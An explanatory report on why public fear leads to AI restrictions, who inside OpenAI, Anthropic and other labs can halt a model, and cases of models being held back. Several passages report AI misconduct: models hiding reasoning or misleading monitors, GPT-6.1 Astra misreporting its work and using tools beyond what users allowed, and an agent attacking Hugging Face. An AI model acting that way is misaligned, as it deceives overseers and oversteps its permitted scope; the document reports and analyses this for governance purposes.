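People can also fear a technology without wanting it restricted further. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study by Slovic's group with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Both studies asked how many times safer each item would have to be for its risk to be acceptable. In 1978, participants mostly wanted the biggest safety improvements in the items that seemed riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups that answered. In 2013, participants ranked the risks in nearly the same order, but the correlations had fallen to 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. They rated handguns the riskiest item but, on average, found the current level of risk from handguns about acceptable.

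The 2013 study had a small sample and some strange answers, such as participants wanting skiing to be seven to twelve times safer. It is still a reason not to assume that a high fear score means people want a new rule.

Fear of a technology may also be less likely to lead to restrictions if people find the technology useful. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, reports evidence that people judge AI more by how useful it seems than by how much they fear it. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), research on many technologies has found that people tend to see the useful ones as safer. A developer with a popular product is therefore somewhat protected from restrictions in a way the nuclear industry was not.

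Officials who think the public is overreacting may turn to experts for a calmer estimate. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), US registered voters rated existential risks from AI as more likely than AI experts did. The experts of the 1970s could check most of their judgements against annual deaths, but nobody has a comparable count for loss of control, so the AI experts' lower estimate is a matter of judgement, like the public's.

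### How fear spreads

Most people hear about a hazard from others and never experience it themselves. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why events that technical experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm and large economic effects. It compares news of a hazard to a signal passing through relay stations, such as scientists, journalists, campaign groups and friends, each of which can strengthen, weaken or reinterpret it. In this account, amplification occurs both when information about the risk passes from one group to another and when society responds. The responses then have effects of their own. People might stop buying a product, for instance, or demand a law that also covers companies with no part in the original event.

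This account predicts that the size of the reaction will depend on the damage done and also on who passes the news on and what they add. News of a trivial harm can spread widely. For example, outlets in several countries covered the false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police. But coverage is only the start of the process, and nobody has shown that this story changed what readers feared.

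Experiments support part of the theory. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew as it went. The theory is much harder to test on a whole society because it allows groups to weaken the perceived risk as well as strengthen it, as Kasperson (2012) says in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*. Since it can explain both panic and indifference, it is hard to refute and not much help in forecasting. The word "amplification" also suggests that there is a correct level of risk to start from, and experts disagree about what that level is for loss of control. Evidence on AI in particular is thin. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers systems built for specific tasks, found little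 systematic research on how people form their perceptions of the risks.

#### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a more specific mechanism, based on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event to be likely if examples come easily to mind. A striking event gets people talking about a danger. The talk makes examples easier to recall, so the danger seems more likely, and people talk about it more.

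Two motives keep this process going. Some people know little about the danger and take other people's beliefs as evidence. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade and stress that joining one is not irrational. Others privately doubt the danger but go along with the crowd to avoid disapproval, which is a reputational cascade. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies or officials who understand the process and try to set it off. They give the example of environmental organisations that drew attention to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to support their case for tighter regulation.

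The theory predicts fast, one-sided changes in what people say in public, followed by laws that may be out of proportion to the danger. Kuran and Sunstein therefore wanted to better protect civil servants from sudden public demands and to give the public a scientific database of risks. They also accepted that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention to long-neglected problems.

Their main evidence is case studies of scares they consider exaggerated, which makes cascades look more harmful than a sample of all scares might. It is also hard to tell a cascade from people sensibly changing their minds after good evidence appears. Separating the two would require comparing what people say in public with what they believe in private, or finding out how many independent sources of evidence they rely on.

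Polls of American opinion on AI hardly moved after July 2026, so there doesn't seem to have been a national cascade that summer. But general opinion polls would not detect a cascade in a smaller group. Kuran and Sunstein describe "local" cascades within a profession, region or circle of activists, and people at AI companies, in Congress or in the safety field may have influenced one another in this way.

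### Events that put a risk on the agenda

Officials have far more problems than they have time to address. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how a focusing event can push one of these problems to the top of their agenda. He defined such an event as sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, and known to policymakers and the public at almost the same moment. Its suddenness leaves groups that benefit from existing policy no time to keep the issue quiet, and the event gives groups that want change a fresh example to point to.

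Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using records such as congressional testimony. Events led to more policy discussion when an organised community already had proposals. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for better preparation, but hurricanes had fewer such advocates, and Congress talked more about relief. On this view, an incident gives an existing proposal a better chance but rarely gives lawmakers new ideas, so the rule they adopt may suit the people who proposed it better than it suits the incident.

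Many disasters lead to little more than hearings, so a focusing event makes a restriction more likely but does not guarantee one. Researchers also tend to identify focusing events by the attention they received, which makes the theory easy to confirm in hindsight. The Hugging Face attack fits most of Birkland's definition, although it became public in stages over about six weeks. The gradual disclosure gave OpenAI more influence over the story than an oil company has when a tanker runs aground.

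### Who gets the blame

Officials who decide how to handle a risk have a personal stake in the decision. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood argues that much of what governments do makes sense as an effort to avoid blame. People blame a person or organization they believe could have prevented a harm. They also notice losses more than equal gains, so an official may get little credit for many sound decisions and lose their job over one bad one.

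Hood describes several ways officials can limit blame. They can manage how events are presented, by apologising or changing the subject. They can pass responsibility to another body, such as an independent regulator or a contractor. They can choose a policy that is easy to defend later, such as following a fixed procedure or banning an activity outright.

Officials' desire to avoid blame usually favours restriction after a visible failure. If an official leaves a dangerous system alone, reporters may later be able to interview its victims. The victims of a needless restriction are much harder to find, because nobody knows who would have benefited from a product that never appeared. But blame avoidance can also delay restriction. Before any disaster, an official may prefer to leave the matter to another agency or to the companies, so that someone else is responsible if it goes wrong. And when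 a restricted industry is large and well organised, it can make sure that the official hears about the harm the restriction does.

The evidence is weakest on officials' motives. An official who fears a catastrophe and one who fears only a bad headline may sign the same order, and both will say it protects the public. The theory that officials act to avoid blame is more convincing when they choose a measure that shields them but does little about the danger.

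### When fear leads to research instead

Fear of a technology doesn't always lead to a restriction. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a pattern that repeated with radio, television, video games and social media. A new technology becomes popular with young people, and adults start to worry about it. Politicians take up the concern but ask scientists whether it is justified. The scientists have no settled theory or methods for studying the new technology, so they start almost from scratch and repeat many of the debates about the previous one. By the time they have useful results, the public has moved on to a newer technology, and the cycle starts again.

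Orben thus predicts that policy will arrive too late to be useful, while Kuran and Sunstein worry that it will arrive too early. Both can happen with the same technology if lawmakers pass a hasty rule about one vivid danger and wait years for evidence on the rest.

Her account is a historical argument about media and young people, where effects are often small and hard to separate from everything else in a child's life. By contrast, AI agents that break into computers leave records that investigators can examine within weeks. Her account therefore fits worries about AI chatbots and children better than worries about loss of control. The word "panic" can also mislead, because earlier generations' exaggerated fears about radio don't show whether a later fear of a different technology is correct. But researchers who study loss of control do face the same risk of starting from scratch on each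 new AI model after its successor is already on sale.

### The overseer's two errors

An overseer who suspects a system is dangerous can err by restricting a harmless system (a false alarm) or by leaving a dangerous one alone (a missed threat). Reducing one error usually increases the other. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that the advice to "be cautious" cannot settle this choice, because precautions also create hazards. For example, restricting an AI system that finds software flaws might leave those flaws for criminals to find.

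A small calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, H the harm if it is real and nobody restricts the system, and C the cost of a needless restriction. Assume for now that a restriction averts the whole harm. Leaving the system alone then has an expected loss of pH, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. The overseer should restrict when

pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + H).

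(A restriction costs something even when the threat is real. The formula allows for this if H means the harm averted minus that cost.)

Suppose a missed threat is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so that C = 1 and H = 19. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%, and an overseer who follows this rule will restrict many systems that turn out to be harmless. Among systems with exactly a 5% chance of being dangerous, 19 out of 20 restrictions would be needless, but the one needed restriction would prevent as much harm as the other 19 caused. A run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that an overseer is too cautious.

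The next table shows what happens to the threshold when the pressures on the overseer change.

| Situation | C | H | Restrict when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Overseer gets 99 times as much blame for a missed threat as for a false alarm | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Rivalry makes a needless restriction ten times as costly | 10 | 19 | about 34% |
| Both the blame and the rivalry | 10 | 99 | about 9% |
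| Restriction averts only a fifth of the harm | 1 | 3.8 | about 21% |

Blame lowers the threshold for restricting a system because the overseer weighs how each error would affect them personally instead of how it would affect society. At a 2% chance of danger, this overseer restricts the system even though the public's own figures favor leaving it alone.

Rivalry makes a restriction harder to justify. A company that halts a model may lose customers to a competitor, and a government may fear that another country will take the lead. In the example, a one-in-four chance of serious harm would then no longer be enough to justify a restriction, even if no one doubted the danger. Rivalry can also reduce what a restriction achieves, since a competitor may build a similar system anyway. In the last row of the table, C is back at 1, but a restriction that averts only a fifth of the harm still needs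 about four times as much suspicion to justify it. An agreement among rivals to stop together would reduce both problems, if they could check that the others were keeping to it.

The theories of fear fit the same formula. Dread may lead people to overestimate H. A cascade can raise people's estimate of p without any new evidence about the system, and a focusing event can raise it for good or bad reasons.

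#### Pauses that can end

So far the overseer has had only two options, but many restrictions are temporary. Suppose a short pause causes a loss of 0.1 if it proves needless, a tenth of the loss from a lasting ban. During the pause, the system does no harm and testers examine it. Their test detects four out of five real threats and never flags a harmless system. If they find a threat, the overseer bans the system. Otherwise, the pause ends.

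With H still at 19, leaving the system alone has an expected loss of 19p and an immediate ban has one of 1 − p. The pause has an expected loss of 0.1(1 − p) + 3.8p, where 3.8p comes from the fifth of real threats that the test misses. The overseer should therefore leave the system alone if p is below about 0.7%, pause and test it if p is between about 0.7% and 19%, and ban it at once if p is above that. With a good pause available, the overseer should act on much weaker suspicion, but should also pause in many cases where the simpler rule would have led to a ban.

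Most of that advantage comes from the test. Without it, the overseer ends the pause with the same p and faces the same decision, having already lost 0.1. If the overseer extends the pause each time, the total loss from ten needless pauses is as large as the loss from a ban. An exit condition should therefore name the evidence that would end the pause, not just a date, and someone should be gathering that evidence during the pause.

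#### Harm that nobody can undo

If people can repair the damage from a missed threat, the harm from missing it (H) stays moderate, and an overseer can allow a system and correct the mistake later. The overseer can't do that if the damage is irreversible. If H rises to 999 while the harm from a needless restriction (C) stays at 1, the threshold for restricting the system falls to a 0.1% probability that it is a threat.

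The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that expecting better information is a further reason for caution. Their example was building on wild land. Waiting has a value of its own because it keeps both choices open, while a developer who builds cannot restore the wilderness after learning that it was worth more.

The same reasoning can count against a restriction. A company may lose a research team during a long pause, and a legislature may never repeal a temporary law. An overseer who expects this should count the harm of a lasting ban, even if the order is labeled temporary.

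When the harm H is very large, the decision to restrict depends almost entirely on its probability p, which is the number people know least about. At a threshold of 0.1%, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 will want a restriction, and someone who puts it at one in 10,000 will not. Neither can prove the other wrong if the event is unprecedented. If H is infinite, any chance above zero justifies any finite cost. Few people would accept that for every imaginable disaster, so an overseer needs some evidence that a particular danger is plausible before this calculation is useful.

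#### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up harms and costs as if they all fell on one person. But a developer's shareholders may bear most of the cost of a pause, while the people harmed without one are strangers whose computers an agent attacks. Two overseers who answer to different people can therefore disagree about whether to pause, even if they have the same estimate of p.

It also assumes that p is fixed and that the overseer knows it. Much of the information about p comes from the developer, which may have reasons to make the danger look smaller, or larger if it wants rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Punishing a company whenever it reports an incident would make such reports rarer and later estimates of p less accurate. Looking at a single decision also misses the harm done by repeated false alarms, since people who have sat through several may ignore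 the next warning.

Real restrictions vary in strength, from requiring a person's approval for certain actions to shutting a model down, and each would need its own C and its own estimate of the harm it prevents. A narrow limit with a small C can be worth imposing at a level of suspicion too low to justify a shutdown.

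## Who inside an AI company can stop a model?

Management usually decides whether an AI company trains or releases a model, but some companies have given other bodies some power over that decision. At OpenAI, a committee of a nonprofit's board can block a release. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors, who oversee the chief executive. At both companies, the researchers and managers who know most about a model's dangers mostly lack the power to overrule management.

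### OpenAI

OpenAI's main rules for dangerous models are in its Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI may not always have to seek the group's advice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before it reaches customers, but says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

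In May 2024, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that sits above management. OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company resolves any safety concerns. The committee's powers became firmer because of a dispute about OpenAI's legal form.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later planned to free its business from the nonprofit's oversight. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it kept the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 they allowed OpenAI to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside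 profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company. Through a special class of shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

The attorneys general attached conditions, which appear in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Several bear on who can stop a model:

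- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk limits.
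- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive.

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to court, so these powers don't rest only on the company's promise. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role."

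The memorandum mentions halting the release of models but not halting a training run or an internal test. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development", so it could probably demand changes to training. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, points out that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. This matters because the attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal test, not a release.

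The committee also needs to hear about a danger before it can act. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to oversee the company. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs that OpenAI's incident-response leaders missed in May and June 2026.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. Whether it does also affects the committee, which presumably relies on the company's own assessments.

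Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. For almost a year after the restructuring, Kolter was the only one who did not. In September 2026 the foundation appointed a second director who is not on the company's board, though he or she observes it without a vote. This appears to meet Delaware's condition that there be two such directors within a year. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for the directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." They must legally ignore those profits when they decide about safety, but outsiders cannot see how they decide.

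### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic decided this was not enough, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, the legal document for investors, sets out who votes on what. NDTV Profit describes five classes of shares, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains how the founders vote theirs.

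| Share class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors (four of seven) |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders control | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| A | Public investors | One vote per share, 49.9% in total on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
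| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four of them can outvote all the public investors put together.

The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, it would presumably have to install directors willing to vote him out. It would face the same problem in stopping a model, since it has power over who sits on the board but not over what the company trains or sells. It is also unclear whether the board would make that decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

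This arrangement suits a long disagreement about the company's direction better than an emergency. Trustees who disliked management's attitude to risk could change the board over months, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days.

The trustees are independent in some respects. Anthropic pays them only for their time and service, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and one trustee, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). That move was not improper, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to upset its leaders.

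By late October the trust had four members: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. None is known mainly for AI safety work, so they probably rely heavily on Anthropic or outside advisers to tell them how dangerous a model is.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust is meant to check management, but the same report describes how it has also allowed a manager to have a role in nominating directors. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief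 executive's sister, on that committee.

Anthropic's prospectus makes it easier for the company's leaders to stop a model, but does not oblige them to. It warns investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if that lowers the share price. Shareholders who bought in after reading that warning will find it harder to complain about a halt.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

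Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no nonprofit or trust that appoints their directors. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls most of its votes. xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power in its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

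Google and Meta have both published risk limits for their models, and their safety staff can recommend a halt. A controlling founder has enough power to stop a model easily, but nobody else inside the company can force him to.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board of a leading AI company has openly tested its power against staff and investors only once. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Investors also pressed for his return. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

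People still dispute why the board acted. An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not concerns about AI safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are partly compatible, since directors can lose trust in an executive over what he tells them about safety without believing that any particular model is dangerous.

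The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model, but better evidence about a board's power in general. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its employees. Today's OpenAI Foundation could replace the business's entire board and still face the same difficulty. If employees shared the directors' fears about a model, though, their threat to leave would strengthen a board that wanted to stop it.

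### Written promises to stop

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises to strengthen safeguards or halt. Setting it early helps because the company decides what would be too dangerous before it has a finished model to sell.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity as a model's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach this threshold.

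When a model crosses a threshold, companies have often added safeguards rather than stopped the model. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protection against theft of the model and against jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block). Two months earlier, Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but released a preview of the model anyway. Newman and colleagues argue that companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. Currently, the same company usually sets the threshold, tests the model against it and decides how to respond to the result.

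A company can also rewrite the threshold. In its framework, OpenAI promises to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had also said that it would update the framework with suitable safeguards before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company had begun the rewrite in August because, it said, most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. The new rules may be stricter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, a considerable expense for a company to accept voluntarily.

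These promises also differ in legal force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and with European rules. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this second framework. Not For Private Gain says the framework leaves out the promise to stop development at a critical level and mostly covers models that people outside the company use. If that reading is right, OpenAI faces no penalty under the California law for breaking its promise to stop.

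#### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans to improve safety and regular risk reports.

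The main argument for the change is that when a company has rivals, pausing alone hurts it more and achieves less. A company might also do more good by staying at the frontier, where it can study the strongest models and influence how others treat them.

The case against a promise to pause only with a comfortable lead is that it would rarely apply, because competitors are nearly always close behind. The old promise was valuable largely because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company. Other developers also have less assurance that Anthropic would stop if they did, which makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange.

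Anthropic told Axios in August that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed. In November its spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." Under the 2023 policy, this was an obligation rather than a choice. The difference will matter to critics who distrust management, though people who trust Anthropic's leaders may prefer to let them judge each case.

### Employees

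Employees cannot order a halt, but they can object internally, resign or tell outsiders. They often know about a danger before directors do, and skilled researchers are hard to replace.

At least ten people, several of them senior executives, had quit leading AI companies by June 2025 over serious fears about the technology's power, according to an Axios count cited in a Russian-language report, Холод's *СМИ* (2025). More recently, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain, although his reasons can't be inferred from the timing alone. People who resign in protest give up a well-paid job, which makes their warnings more credible, but they also leave the company with fewer people inclined to object the next time.

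Speaking out while still employed is harder. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns in public. The signers, several of them anonymous, asked the companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who did.

The broadest account of staff opinion so far also relies on anonymous sources. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources also described advanced models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading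 explanations for the people monitoring them. Employees at several companies told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Two dozen sources cannot show how common these views are in companies with thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Outsiders also cannot check what the sources say about unreleased models. But some staff have said similar things under their own names. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research, the work of getting models to do what people intend, wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe." In August, a source had told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about building larger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

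In reply to Mills, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Some employees favour reserving the strongest models for use inside the company, and this is a fair objection to that idea. It applies equally to any oversight body whose clearest power is to block a release.

Employees have more influence when someone outside takes up their concerns. After Mills's article, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. If the employees testified to Congress, lawmakers could question them, which readers of an anonymous account cannot do.

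### Has an internal body ever ordered a halt?

The closest known case comes from testimony in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter as testifying that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." He added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority.

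This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management puts in front of it, but Kolter described requests for a delay, which management seems to have accepted. The group's account does not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted, so we cannot tell whether the committee caught a serious danger or asked for another week of testing. His testimony also does not show what would happen if Altman refused a request.

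No public record shows an internal body at any of these companies ordering a halt against management's wishes. OpenAI has presented its 2026 pauses as the company's own decisions and has not said publicly that the committee ordered them. For Anthropic's trust and its safety and risk committee, there is no public account comparable to Kolter's testimony.

The lack of a record does not prove that these bodies are powerless. Managers who expect a committee to reject a model may hold it back themselves, and companies rarely publish what happens in board meetings. OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose in that report when and how the committee has delayed or halted a model.

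## When have AI companies held back their own models?

AI companies have held back their own models at least a dozen times since 2019, usually for days or weeks. Until 2026 they mostly delayed releases. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some training and internal use, which is much harder for outsiders to check than a delayed release.

### Delayed releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of passable English, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published a replica. GPT-2 could only produce text, so the worry was misuse rather than loss of control. Some researchers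 accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and critics still make the same accusation about newer delays.

Anthropic's delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 was much shorter. Members of its safety team warned Dario Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a Spanish-language account of Bloomberg's reporting, describes how he held the release for tests, even though he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model fell short of that level, and Anthropic released it. The delay was well designed because a written standard set what the tests had to determine.

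In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model without setting such a standard. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learns in training. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a report in Greek, quotes Sam Altman as saying that the company needed time for more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. He pointed out that OpenAI could not recall the weights once they were out, which is a good reason for extra caution. But safety was not the only consideration. OpenAI had already delayed the model by a month after an unexpected research result, and the executive in charge said he wanted a model the company could be proud of in every respect. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

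In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The partners could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a critic of the company, cites a later statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If so, few AI companies on record have given up more by delaying a model, though some customers had Mythos for part of that time.

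Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 inside ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had called off the release because of internal test results, and OpenAI confirmed it.

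Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and could handle complex jobs alone. The model was also less likely to stop before finishing a task, a habit OpenAI calls "model laziness".

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of its actions. A user who relies on such an account may approve work the model never did, or miss something it should not have done.

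The other failure was in what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", or keeping to what the user has allowed. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

Jain told the Journal that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". For example, a user who asks an agent to repair a program wants it to try again if the first repair fails, but to stop and ask if the next attempt needs a password the user never offered. A model trained mainly to finish tasks may treat the missing password as one more obstacle. Training that makes a model less likely to give up can then also make it more likely to overstep, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack suggests. It could also encourage false reports, if the model gets as much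 reward for claiming to have finished as for finishing. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because OpenAI was still looking for the root cause when it cancelled the release.

The trade-off need not be permanent. An agent could work hard within its limits and ask its user whenever it reached one, though this would mean more interruptions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will build later GPT-6 models on the same base and use further training to reward the right behaviour. That plan makes sense if the fault arose late in training.

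OpenAI therefore cancelled the product but kept the underlying model. The cancellation protected customers, who would otherwise have given the model access to their files and accounts, but it did much less to protect anyone the model might harm from inside OpenAI's laboratory. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it".

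### Pauses in training and internal use

Developers train a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A company can halt either stage, or prevent its own staff and systems from running a finished model.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time before restarting them. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) training for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to monitor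 more of its work. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August while smaller runs produced evidence about the model's behaviour.

OpenAI also paused many jobs involving Astra because it decided on 7 August that the model might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had promised that a model at the lower "High" level would have adequate safeguards before release, and that a Critical model would have them during development too. The jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

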